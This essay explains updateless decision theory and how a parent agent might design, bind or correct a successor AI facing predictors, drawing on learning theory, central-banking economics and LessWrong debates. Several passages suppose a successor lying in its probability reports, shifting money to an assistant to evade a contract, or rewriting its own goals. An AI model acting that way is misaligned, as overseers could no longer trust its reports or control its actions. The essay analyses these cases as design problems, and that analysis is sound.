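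The paper represents such situations as Newcomblike decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent's next state and reward depend on its current state and act. In a Newcomblike process, they may also depend directly on the probabilities the agent's policy assigns to its acts.

In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The average rewards are:

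Taking one box: 10p

Taking both boxes: 5 + 10p

The policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

For any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the policy's average reward is highest when p is 1, so the best policy always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each act in each state, revise the estimates with experience, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it selects is the best available given that the agent has that policy. The only ratifiable policy in their version of Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, so a learner that settles earns 5 per game when it could have earned 10. Better estimates wouldn't help, since the proof assumes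 that the estimates become accurate.

The result depends on the predictor in the paper reading only the policy's probabilities. When a learner that nearly always takes both boxes experiments with taking one, it almost always finds that box empty. If the predictor foresaw each individual act, the learner would occasionally try taking one box, find it full, and learn to do so regularly.

The learner loses because it judges each act as if its policy were fixed, much as a CDT agent treats the prediction as fixed. Updating doesn't cause the loss, since the boxes in this problem are opaque. An agent that observes its state before acting faces the same restriction in every state it keeps visiting, so the theorem also applies when the observation depends on the policy.

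A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In Death in Damascus, a person chooses between two cities, and Death goes wherever it predicts the person will be. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that nearly always takes its top-rated act can't settle on an even mixture. In simulations of a rock-paper-scissors game where losing was ten times as bad as winning was good, such learners kept switching between moves in ever longer cycles.

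Bell and colleagues add that their examples exaggerate the problem, because most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. Most of a car's surroundings respond to what the car does, not to its policy. For example, the car's policy for icy roads doesn't make ice more likely. Demski and colleagues' condition can therefore hold for most of a successor's decisions even if a few violate it badly.

### Learners that take account of the response

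Other kinds of learner can avoid the trap that Bell and colleagues describe. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reports that its learner, which is used in the follow-up to Theorem 3, learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But these learners generally agree with EDT, which still takes both boxes when the agent can see the million.

Another approach is to evaluate whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares a range of policies, including randomized ones. Where it can't assign probabilities to its hypotheses, it judges each policy by its worst expected result. They tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one. If the predictor's accuracy is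 α, always taking one box earns an average of 10α dollars and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy on each side of this threshold.

This task was easier than the one Bell and colleagues set their learners, because the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps their expected value as a separate term, so its evaluations before and after the observation agree. The Newcomb test didn't cover this unusual way of updating, because the agent had nothing to learn.

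Researchers in performative reinforcement learning study a similar problem, in which deploying a policy changes the environment. For example, a recommendation system may change what its users want. The usual method is to train a policy, deploy it, retrain it on the resulting environment, and repeat. Chen and Huang (2025) explain in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this method aims for a stable policy, one that is the best response to the environment it has produced. A stable policy can be worse than the optimal one, just as taking both boxes is worse than taking one in Newcomb's problem.

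Chen and Huang's algorithm instead makes small changes to the deployed policy and measures the resulting change in total reward, including the effect of the environment's response. They prove that it approaches the optimal policy in reasonable computing time. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that its response is not too strong relative to a bonus the learner gets for acting randomly. The guarantee is therefore better suited to drivers who gradually adjust to a new kind of car than to Omega.

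*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) allows the environment to respond abruptly and the learner to choose at random among several policies. Learners can then always approach a weak, local form of stability, but in some environments no mixture of policies comes close to being stable against every alternative. Even stability against every alternative wouldn't satisfy the parent, because it tests each alternative in the environments that the deployed policies produce, not in the one the alternative would produce. Always taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem therefore still counts as stable.

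### The price of updating

A parent that can't rule out such cases can estimate the expected loss from them. Suppose updating leads to the wrong choice, as judged by the prior, in a fraction ε of the successor's decisions, and the parent loses L on average each time. An updateful successor then loses about εL per decision. A well-functioning updateless successor would choose equally well in the remaining decisions, so the parent should give up at most εL per decision for an updateless design.

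In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, L is $4,950. If one decision in a million is of this kind, the updateful successor loses about half a cent per decision. In the transparent boxes problem with a 99% accurate predictor, L is $979,010, and at the same frequency the successor loses about 98 cents per decision.

An updateless design may need more computing for every decision, because the successor has to consider situations it isn't in. It may also cost more to develop. If the extra running cost is c per decision and the extra development cost is K, the design pays for itself over N decisions when

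N · (εL − c) > K

If development costs $1 million, running costs don't increase, and there is one mugging per million decisions, this takes about 202 million decisions. A single successor might never make that many, but a design that runs on many machines could.

Protection against rare problems can worsen results in ordinary conditions. Aryal and colleagues also tested their cautious agent on a choice between two slot machines, where in some worlds the better machine could lose the player 1,000 units. When only 1% of worlds were dangerous, the cautious agent's median shortfall from the best possible play was 39.6 units, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that knew the odds. When 99% were dangerous and the Bayesian agent wrongly believed 1% were, the cautious agent's shortfall was 9.6 and the Bayesian's was 609.6. The cautious agent did worse in the safer setting because it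 planned for the worst case, not because it was updateless, but a parent considering an updateless design faces a similar trade-off.

The frequency ε can depend on which successor the parent builds. Blackmailers look for targets that will pay, and drivers cut in front of cars that they know will brake. The parent therefore has to estimate ε for a world where others know how its successor behaves. The company's random test of its car would give an estimate of ε close to zero, because the other drivers didn't know which driving style the car was using.

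## Can a parent correct an updating successor by other means?

An updateless design can do a parent more harm than good, especially if the successor will rarely meet a predictor. The parent could instead build an ordinary updateful successor and change its incentives, values or powers so that it pays in counterfactual mugging.

### Binding the successor

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a contract that takes $1,000 from an agent that refuses to pay, but a much smaller penalty would work. Paying after tails costs $100, so a penalty of $101 is enough to make an updateful successor pay. Because the successor pays, nobody collects the penalty, and the parent keeps the full expected gain of $4,950, less the cost of arranging the contract. The penalty has to be larger if enforcement is doubtful. A successor that expects to get away with refusing nine times in ten will pay only if the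 penalty is above $1,000.

The penalty must also cost the parent something. A loyal successor wants its parent to be rich, so a fine that goes to the parent wouldn't deter it. Nesov's contract avoids this problem by having the fine go to a third party. But after tails, the third party expects to collect nothing, because the successor is about to pay Omega. The successor could offer the third party $50 to cancel the contract, and both would gain. Omega would foresee this, so the contract has to rule it out.

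Alternatively, the parent can remove the option of refusing. For example, it could leave $100 with a bank, along with irrevocable instructions to hand the money over if Omega asks.

Both methods work only if Omega can foresee their effect. If Omega examines the successor's decision rule but doesn't know about the contract, it will predict a refusal and withhold the prize on heads. The successor will still pay on tails, so with Nesov's figures the parent will lose $50 on average. With the same figures, the contract is worthwhile if the chance that Omega will take it into account is more than 1%.

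### Changing what the successor values

A parent could also leave the successor free to refuse but give it a utility function that makes it prefer to pay. One can construct such a function, as an illustration, from the parent's own calculation. Let o be the request for money, and let u(o′; a) be the payoff in situation o′ if the successor would respond to the request with act a. The parent values this response at

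P(o) · u(o; a) + Σ P(o′) · u(o′; a)

where the sum runs over the other situations. Dividing by P(o) doesn't change which response scores highest, and it gives the successor's new utility function:

u*(a) = u(o; a) + Σ [P(o′) / P(o)] · u(o′; a)

The successor counts its actual payoff in full and adds its payoff in every other situation, weighted by how probable that situation was relative to its own. Heads and tails were equally probable, so after tails the heads payoff has a weight of 1. Paying scores −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900, and refusing scores $0. If the probability of heads had been 1%, the weight would be 1/99 and paying would score about $1.

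The division is harmless here because the successor's response doesn't affect the coin. With transparent boxes, the response to a full box changes how likely a full box is, so the utility function has to use the undivided sum. Leaving the $1,000 then scores $990,010 and taking it scores $11,000.

A successor with this utility function still updates on seeing tails and maximizes expected utility, but it behaves exactly like an updateless successor. Other values could have a similar effect. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* derives the usual updateless recommendations from something like a wish to cooperate with one's past self.

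A LessWrong post, *UDT agents as deontologists*, interprets updateless agents this way, as caring only about whether their present act maximizes a fixed function their builder gave them. Omega can take $100 from such an agent but can't make it worse off by its own standards, because the agent values paying most. A commenter objected that one could interpret any possible agent this way.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a result that supports the commenter. It divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner might ignore the rewards. A successor that pays Omega might therefore want only money and plan updatelessly, or it might plan in the ordinary way and value doing what the policy prescribes.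 The paper argues that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. To tell which kind of successor it has, a parent needs to know how the successor was built, or make assumptions that the successor's behaviour can't confirm.

### A central banker who dislikes inflation

Economists have studied a similar correction in monetary policy. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, consider an economy in which unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Once people have formed their expectations, the government can gain by creating extra inflation. People foresee this and expect the higher rate, so the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. It would do better if the government had to keep prices stable. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers needn't be "stupid or evil". They choose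 what is best in the current situation, but the public has already acted on a forecast of that choice, just as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker acts on a forecast of whether the hitchhiker will pay.

For example, suppose inflation of x% reduces society's welfare by x²/2 units, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation adds 6 units. The government raises inflation to 6%, where the harm from a little more would equal the benefit. People expect 6%, so the benefit disappears and society loses 18 units.

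In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example, a banker who weighs the harm from inflation three times as heavily as society does will stop at 2% inflation, where society's loss is only 2 units. The example makes extreme dislike of inflation look ideal because it leaves out economic shocks. In Rogoff's model, a banker with such an extreme dislike does too little to steady employment when supply shocks are large, so the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

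The constructed utility function for counterfactual mugging has no such drawback, because it gives each response the value the parent would give it. Economists have also found more precise corrections than Rogoff's. Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, gives the bank a lower inflation target and leaves the weight on inflation unchanged. In the example, a target of −6% makes the bank choose zero inflation. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, instead ties the banker's rewards to actual inflation. A fine worth 6 units to the banker for each point of inflation would also bring inflation to zero. Walsh's contract preserves the best response to shocks even when the bank has private information.

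Rogoff's remedy works only if the public can tell what kind of banker it has. Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* discusses the objection that nobody can be certain of a banker's preferences, and suggests that people can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) identifies a similar condition for an AI system that changes its own goals to win better treatment. Others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function, or the change won't affect how they treat it.

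### If the parent changes its mind

A government that later wants surprise inflation will also want to release its banker from the contract. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, therefore argues that such contracts don't remove the motive for inconsistency but "merely relocate it". Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, shows that a government that can't commit itself won't choose the optimal contract in the first place. In Bilbiie's models, making the contract costly to change only postpones the problem, unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it.

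Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply to McCallum that political institutions can make renegotiation costly. Rogoff likewise thinks an independent central bank can help even if the legislature can abolish it, as long as doing so takes time. Kydland and Prescott suggest having new policy rules take effect only after a two-year delay.

An updateful parent has the same temptation in counterfactual mugging. If it sees the coin land tails, it can save $100 by releasing its successor from the contract. But Omega asks only once, so it could be enough for the contract to take longer to cancel than Omega will wait for an answer.

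### Separating estimates from acts

The parent can also divide authority between the successor and a policy that the parent fixes in advance. The successor reports its probabilities, and the policy determines how to act on them. In counterfactual mugging, the successor reports that the coin certainly landed tails, and the policy is to pay Omega $100.

Weaver suggests a similar division for agents that reason by proof in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Such an agent finds it hard to justify giving another agent general permission to act. If the second agent may only think, the first must decide whether to trust its conclusions, which is easier. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

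But the successor still chooses what to report. If it wants to save its parent money and knows the policy, it can avoid the payment by reporting heads. Omega would foresee the lie and withhold the prize. The parent could penalize inaccurate reports, for example by K · (1 − p)², where p is the probability the successor gave to the true outcome. Suppose the policy pays only if the reported probability of tails is above 50%. The cheapest lie that avoids the payment is to report exactly 50%, which costs K/4. For this to exceed the $100 saved, K must be more than $400. The parent could instead build a successor that cares only about accuracy. Dividing authority therefore still requires a penalty or a change in values, unless the successor doesn't know how the parent will use its reports.

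*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes another way to separate choices from acts. In its version of Chicken, two players each decide whether to dare or swerve. Both lose 9 if both dare, and both gain 3 if both swerve. Before playing, they agree to treat their choices as tokens and to convert each pair of tokens into acts and payments. Under the agreement, each player gets half the original payoff plus 2.5, so both lose only 2 if both choose dare, and both gain 4 if both choose swerve. The strategic problem is otherwise the same, so the players should choose as they would have before. No pair of choices leaves either player worse off than it would have without the agreement.

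A parent could accept this kind of agreement without predicting its successor's choice, which satisfies the Vingean principle. But the agreement is designed to preserve how the successor chooses, so it wouldn't make a successor that refuses to pay Omega start paying.

### Games the parent did not foresee

Suppose the contract takes $101 whenever the successor refuses a predictor's request, and Omega then changes its terms.

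| Price on tails | Prize on heads | Successor's response on tails | Average result | Best policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10,000 | Pays | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| $200 | $20,000 | Refuses and loses $101 | −$50.50 | +$9,900 |
| $10,000 | $100 | Refuses and loses $101 | −$50.50 | $0 |
| $50 | $20 | Pays | −$15 | $0 |

The penalty is too small in the second case, punishes the response the parent wants in the third, and makes the successor accept a bad bargain in the fourth. The parent could write a more general contract that penalizes refusal by more than the price, but only when paying is the better policy according to the prior. Whoever enforced this contract would have to do the updateless calculation, and the successor would have to anticipate the result.

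Rogoff sees a similar problem with writing monetary policy into a constitution. Legislators in 1960 would have had little idea what response to prescribe for the later oil shocks. A vague exception for emergencies would allow more flexibility, but governments could abuse it. A fixed policy for acting on the successor's reports has the same limitation, because it contains no instruction for a game the parent never considered.

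Altered values can also be too narrow. A successor that values paying Omega at $10,000 will give $100 to an impostor who never tossed a coin. The constructed function u* avoids this because it gives no credit when paying would have earned nothing on heads. But to use u*, the successor has to work out its payoffs in the other situations each time, which is most of the work an updateless agent does.

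### Responses that depend on one another

Correcting one of the successor's responses can leave the parent worse off if another stays uncorrected. Suppose Omega draws one of three equally likely cards. It asks for $100 if the card is red or blue. If the card is green, it pays $10,000, but only if the successor would have paid on both red and blue. Paying on both is worth about $3,267 on average. If the parent penalizes refusal only on red, the successor pays on red, refuses on blue and never wins the prize. The parent then loses about $33 on average, whereas it would have lost nothing without the penalty.

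The function u* can fail here too. A successor that expects to refuse on blue calculates that paying on red is worth −$100, so it refuses on red. By the same reasoning it refuses on blue, as it expected. UDT 1.0 can fail in the same way. The parent can avoid this by choosing the whole policy first and then setting a penalty or reward for each response. Dividing authority makes this easier, since the parent already has to write a complete policy for the cases it foresees.

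### Further delegation

A successor under contract may try to avoid paying Omega by delegating. If the contract binds only the successor, the successor can transfer its money to an assistant after tails and let the assistant refuse to pay. The parent therefore has to prohibit such transfers or make the penalty apply to whoever holds the money.

Altered values are more likely to survive delegation. Miller and colleagues explain that an agent considering a new goal judges it by the goal it already has, and so usually keeps the old one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that it is possible to build an agent that could modify itself in any way but chooses not to. A successor that values the payment to Omega at $9,900, whoever makes it, will want its assistant to pay too, but one that values only its own payments has no reason to pass this preference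 on.

Miller and colleagues also point out that an agent that can change its goals once may change them again. In a story that opens their paper, an AI system gives up its original goal of making only paperclips, then searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that might restore that goal. A predictor that suspected such a mechanism would have less reason to rely on the successor's present values.

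### What a general rule adds

An updateless agent can work out its response when Omega changes the terms, so it does not need a separate correction for each game. In the table above, it would get the best policy's average in every row. With the three cards, UDT 1.1 would choose its responses to red and blue together.

An updateless successor also has no motive to cancel the contract, misreport the coin or hire an assistant that will refuse, because by its own standard it should pay. Like McClennen's resolute agent, it carries out the plan without a device to enforce it. These advantages require that the successor can calculate how its policy affects its payoffs, and that its prior gives some weight to the games it will meet. A parent that expects only one game and knows its terms can get the same result with a $101 penalty.

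## What if the successor knows or reasons far better than the parent's prior?

An updateless successor judges its policies by the prior it started with, no matter how much it learns later. This is a disadvantage if the prior is poor, or if the successor comes to reason much better than the parent that supplied the prior.

### A tax paid to other worlds

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, raises this objection in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (July 2025). Wyeth argues that an updateless agent gives something up in the actual world for a benefit in a world that doesn't exist. Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging has only one such world, the one where the coin landed heads. An agent with a very broad prior has far more. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives some probability to every universe that a computer program could generate, and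 the agent might make sacrifices in the actual universe for gains in any of the others.

Designers already know a lot about which universe they live in, so Wyeth thinks they should want an agent that succeeds in this one, not one that does well on average across all conceivable ones. Such an agent has to learn something before it makes commitments it can't undo. Wyeth expects that agents that stop updating too early will lose out to agents that learned first. If an agent that stopped too early became powerful anyway, through a lucky prior, Wyeth would still count it as a failure, because it would keep using its designers' resources on worlds they don't believe in. Updateless designers would also object, unless their prior nearly matched the agent's.

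Wyeth concludes that agents should update at least until they know what their designers know. But an updateful agent that expects to meet predictors has a reason to rewrite itself, and it might do so while it still knows almost nothing. Wyeth suggests that designers either withhold the ability to self-modify until the agent is about as capable as they are, or give it a prior that makes it wary of changing itself. An agent under the first precaution doesn't tile, which Wyeth accepts.

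Wyeth also says that the real world contains essentially no Newcomb-like problems, so updating loses little. Bell and colleagues expect such problems to be common wherever AI systems deal with people. The objection about priors doesn't depend on who is right, because one kind of payoff that depends on the agent's policy is enough for a bad prior to cause large losses.

### A farm with salty water

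Suppose a farmer buys an updateless program to run a farm. The manufacturer set the program's prior to a 50% chance that the water under the farm is fresh and a 50% chance that it is salty. The farmer has seen a geological survey and thinks the chance of fresh water is 0.1%.

The program first has to choose a crop. Wheat earns $80,000 with fresh water and nothing with salty water, while barley earns $50,000 with either. The program can test the water for free before planting. Planting wheat if the water is fresh and barley if it is salty is worth $65,000 by the program's prior, more than planting either crop regardless. The program tests the water, finds salt and plants barley, as the farmer would have done, so the bad prior has done no harm.

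A seed company that owns a copy of the program's code then asks the program for $100. The company explains that it makes this request every month on farms with salty water. On farms with fresh water it pays $10,000 a month, provided the program would have paid the $100 if the water had been salty. If f is the probability of fresh water, a policy of paying is worth this much a month:

$10,000 · f − $100 · (1 − f)

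This comes to $4,950 by the manufacturer's prior, so the program pays. It comes to −$89.90 by the farmer's beliefs, or a loss of about $1,079 a year. Further tests of the water won't help, because the program is already certain that the water is salty. The evidence that led it to the right crop doesn't affect this decision, because the prior alone determines how much the fresh-water case counts.

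An updateful program with the same bad prior would test the water and refuse to pay. So would an updateless program that started from the farmer's beliefs. The table gives each program's expected monthly result, as judged by the farmer. The last column covers a second game with the same stakes, in which the company tosses a new fair coin each month after examining the program.

| Program | Game about the water | Game about a new coin |
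|---|---|---|
| Updateless, with the manufacturer's prior | −$89.90 | +$4,950 |
| Updateful | $0 | $0 |
| Updateless, with the farmer's beliefs | $0 | +$4,950 |

The third program does at least as well as the others in both games. Wyeth similarly advises people who want to become updateless to do so relative to a reasonably recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment. Wyeth and the defenders of updateless decision theory hardly disagree on this point.

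### When the parent can't write down its beliefs

The farmer's remedy requires someone to state the farmer's beliefs about everything the program might face, in a form the program can use. Demski doubts that designers could do this. In an imagined dialogue in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), designers have narrowed their own prior to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, but can't tell which describes their beliefs better. The AI system they are building will be able to work it out. If P₁ is right, acting on an even mixture of the two would be a catastrophe, so the designers want the system to learn which candidate is correct and act on that one.

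A commenter on the essay replied that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000. The agent knows from its prior that a long calculation would show which is which. Opening an envelope at random has an expected loss of $4,950, leaving both closed gains nothing, and calculating first and then opening the right one gains $100. An agent with enough time will therefore calculate first.

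Demski answers with "nosy neighbors", hypotheses that assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to its makers valuing rainbows and to their valuing puppies, and it will receive evidence that settles which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if its makers value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The table shows the value of each policy under the prior.

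| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what the evidence supports | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to follow the evidence. In the last column, the system makes rainbows even after learning that its makers want puppies, because under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows are also valuable in the puppy world.

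A commenter found it hard to see how such a hypothesis could make sense. Demski points out that a utility function can assign value to the results of mathematical calculations, some of which are good models of other worlds. The argument also holds if these hypotheses are nonsense, since a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense and an agent may have to learn before it can tell which parts to ignore.

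### Updating late

*Open-minded updatelessness* lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence, according to the LessWrong page of that name. In the first version, posted in July 2023, an agent would revise its prior when it became aware of a new possibility or thought further about how to choose priors, according to a commenter who worked on it. Demski's essay extends the idea to ordinary learning.

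Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the same prior updated on everything the agent has observed by time n. Demski states two principles:

Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all of the agent's decisions maximize expected utility by Pₙ.

Eventual Learning: at each time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

An agent can satisfy Learning-UDT while using P₀ throughout, as long as choosing by P₀ eventually leads to the same acts as choosing by P₁, P₂ and the rest. The principle then restricts the prior, which must not contain hypotheses that outweigh the evidence forever. Eventual Learning instead changes how the agent decides. The agent may ignore recent observations, but it may not ignore any observation permanently.

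For example, suppose an agent always uses the beliefs it would have had a year ago. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays whenever Omega asks, because its year-old beliefs never include the latest toss. If Omega instead asks for payment every week on the basis of one original toss, the agent pays for about a year, $5,200 in total, and then stops. The farm program would likewise stop paying the seed company a year after it tested the water.

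This agent is dynamically inconsistent. Before the single toss, it expects every weekly payment, including those after the first year, to be part of a bargain worth $4,950, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to keep paying. In Demski's dialogue, the other speaker raises this objection. The reply is that nobody had proved that UDT itself avoids rewriting, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance anyway. Theorem 3 came later, but it doesn't cover the one-year agent because its proof requires both stages to use the same prior. Demski doesn't insist that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality and uses it mainly to show how easily UDT can fail to learn.

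Demski also considers treating the two sides of the coin as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent starts with $500 and Omega will refer to the same toss on five visits. UDT pays every time, which leaves the agent with nothing on tails. If the agent instead maximizes the product of its final wealth on tails and its final wealth on heads, it should pay k times, where k gives the highest value of

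(500 − 100k) · (500 + 10,000k)

Paying twice gives 6.15 million and paying three times gives 6.10 million, so the agent pays twice and then refuses. The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, on the assumption that each side would have nothing if they failed to agree. Demski admits that the justification is loose. In a single mugging, the side that pays gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to bargain unless the payment is part of a larger agreement.

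### The prior or the updating?

In the comments, Wei Dai is not persuaded by Demski and does not object to an agent that keeps paying in the repeated mugging. Dai also thinks Demski's examples have more to do with philosophy than with learning. In Dai's view, philosophy includes working out what priors are and what they should contain, and reasonable priors would give strange worlds little weight from the start. Demski agrees that philosophy and learning are closely related.

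One way to sort these disagreements is to ask whether each objection would remain if the successor's prior were exactly what the parent now believes. The objection to the farm program would disappear, so it was about the prior. The objections based on nosy neighbors and on Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward updateful behaviour elsewhere, would also disappear if the parent gave these possibilities no weight. In practice, however, the parent may not be able to write a prior that excludes them and still lets the successor learn.

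In the repeated mugging on a single toss, by contrast, everyone agrees that heads was 50% likely at the start, so no correction to the prior would make the agent stop paying. Someone who thinks it should stop after a year, or after two payments, is rejecting updatelessness.

A second commenter argued that no compromise can avoid this choice. For example, a predictor might punish even an agent that updates only on facts about which beliefs it endorses, so the commenter saw no general way to separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Demski is willing to assume that predictors don't punish this kind of update, and points out that an agent facing many decisions can update in some and not in others.

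Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* defends UDT against CDT and EDT but concedes that UDT's dependence on a prior is "a real cost". For any decision problem in which the agent's beliefs match the facts, UDT can specify a procedure with the best average result. But no single procedure is best for all such problems, because the agent has to bring its own prior. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those plus some causal information. Demski thinks the drawback is serious when two agents describe the world in different terms, as people and AI systems may. One possible solution is to store a prior alongside the agent's current beliefs, so the prior can differ from one moment to the next.

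### Committing before thinking

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) applies the objection to agents that interact. Suppose two players each choose whether to press a demand or give way. If only one presses, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, each gets 5, and if both press, each loses 20.

A player that waits to see what the other does will give way if the other has already pressed. An opponent that foresees this will press, so a player that waits gets 0. If a player thinks there is a 90% chance that the other would give way to a firm commitment, committing at once to press has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If both players reason this way, both commit and each loses 20.

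Soto argues that updateless agents are prone to this result because each wants to settle its policy before it learns anything that the other could exploit. A player may even stop thinking about its opponent to avoid discovering that the opponent is sure to press, and then commit based on the vague impressions it began with. Soto compares such agents to gamblers who maximize expected wealth and often go broke where more cautious gamblers survive.

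Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because learning something can't harm an agent that responds to it as its earlier self would have wanted, unless someone specifically punishes the learning. The player can therefore study its opponent for as long as it likes. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximize expected value according to a given prior. Soto still worries that in a complicated world such agents will do worse on average, because they keep acting on a poor prior and fail to coordinate.

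The problem in this game is the prior. Pressing has negative expected value if the other player is more than one-third likely to press too, so two players who each put that chance at 40% would not commit. A defender of updatelessness can say that a good prior includes the possibility of its own mistakes. Soto answers in a further exchange, *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, that the prior has to end somewhere, long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

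### A successor that reasons better

A successor can also learn by thinking. Two agents with the same observations may have worked out different consequences of them. The usual definition of an updateless agent cannot represent this difference, because it assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs from the start.

Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains why this matters. If later stages of an agent learn only empirical facts, such as how a coin landed, the first stage already reasons as well as any later stage. It can choose a policy that assigns an act to each observation, and the later stages can follow the policy without thinking. The first stage gives them control only over a simple rule that it understands.

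If the later stages also learn mathematics, the first stage can't hold a policy that covers everything they might work out. It has to choose a complicated program and run it, which passes control to a stronger reasoner that the first stage doesn't understand. Garrabrant groups this with the problem of how people can direct an AI system more capable than they are. To stay stable, the agent needs a single source of control that is simple enough for its earliest stage to follow, and its later, more powerful stages must keep working on behalf of that source.

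The number of states of knowledge a policy must cover grows quickly even in small cases. Suppose that, for each of 20 digits of pi, the successor might know the digit is odd, know it is even, or not have calculated which. That gives about 3.5 billion possible states of knowledge. A complete policy needs a response for each one, even before accounting for anything the successor observes about its surroundings.

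### A mugging on a digit of pi

Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the successor for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided the successor would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. The parent hasn't calculated the digit and considers the two cases equally likely, so it wants a successor that pays. The successor calculates the digit and finds that it is odd.

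An ideal updateless agent, which knows all of mathematics from the start, refuses to pay. Its prior already assigns a 100% probability to the digit being odd, so a policy of paying loses $100 under that prior. The same agent would pay if Omega had tossed a coin instead, so an agent can be updateless about coins without being updateless about arithmetic.

To satisfy the parent, the successor has to evaluate its policy as if the digit were still 50% likely to be even. This is harder than imagining that a coin landed the other way, because the coin could have landed that way, but an even digit contradicts facts the successor can prove. If it has worked out that the digit is 7, it must set this aside, along with anything else that would reveal the answer. But it can't set aside all of its mathematics, because it needs some to evaluate the policy. Soto, who studied the problem with Demski, concludes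 that the theory leaves open which facts to update on.

Soto argues that the choice involves a trade-off. Before calculating the digit, an updateful successor has a reason not to learn it, because knowing it would make the successor refuse. But the digit might be useful for something else, such as answering a question on a television quiz. If the quiz were the only such use, the successor could commit to calculating the digit, answering the question and then forgetting the result. It can't do this for every fact, because it doesn't know in advance which ones it will need.

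Yudkowsky's reply applies here too. An updateless successor could calculate the digit, win the quiz and then pay Omega, without forgetting anything. This reply is enough for an isolated fact whose uses the successor can foresee, but it helps less when the successor makes a discovery that improves how it evaluates policies. The successor must then either use the discovery and stop judging by the parent's standard alone, or ignore it and give up some of the skill that the parent built it for.

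Being updateless about arithmetic can also preserve old mistakes. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if 91 is not prime, and pays $10,000 to those who would have paid if 91 is prime. A successor whose prior gives 91 a 50% chance of being prime will pay, even after it finds that 91 is 7 × 13. Any parent that can do the multiplication would want it to refuse. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an earlier post, Wyeth warns that such an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth suggests letting an EDT agent choose its own commitments using everything it knows at the time, including any mathematics it has done. This only partly solves the problem, since the agent might commit as soon as it is switched on.

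### The beliefs of a young inductor

Logical inductors, the market-like programs used in earlier attempts at a tiling theorem, can represent an agent that is still working out its mathematics. *Math for AI safety* describes an inductor as setting new prices each day while a slow deductive process proves more theorems.

An updateless agent could use the prices from an early day as its prior. But according to Demski and colleagues, these prices can be almost anything, because the inductor hasn't yet had time to make them coherent. The agent would value a policy of paying at $5,960 if the price of "91 is prime" were 0.6 on the first day, but at −$49.50 if the price were 0.005.

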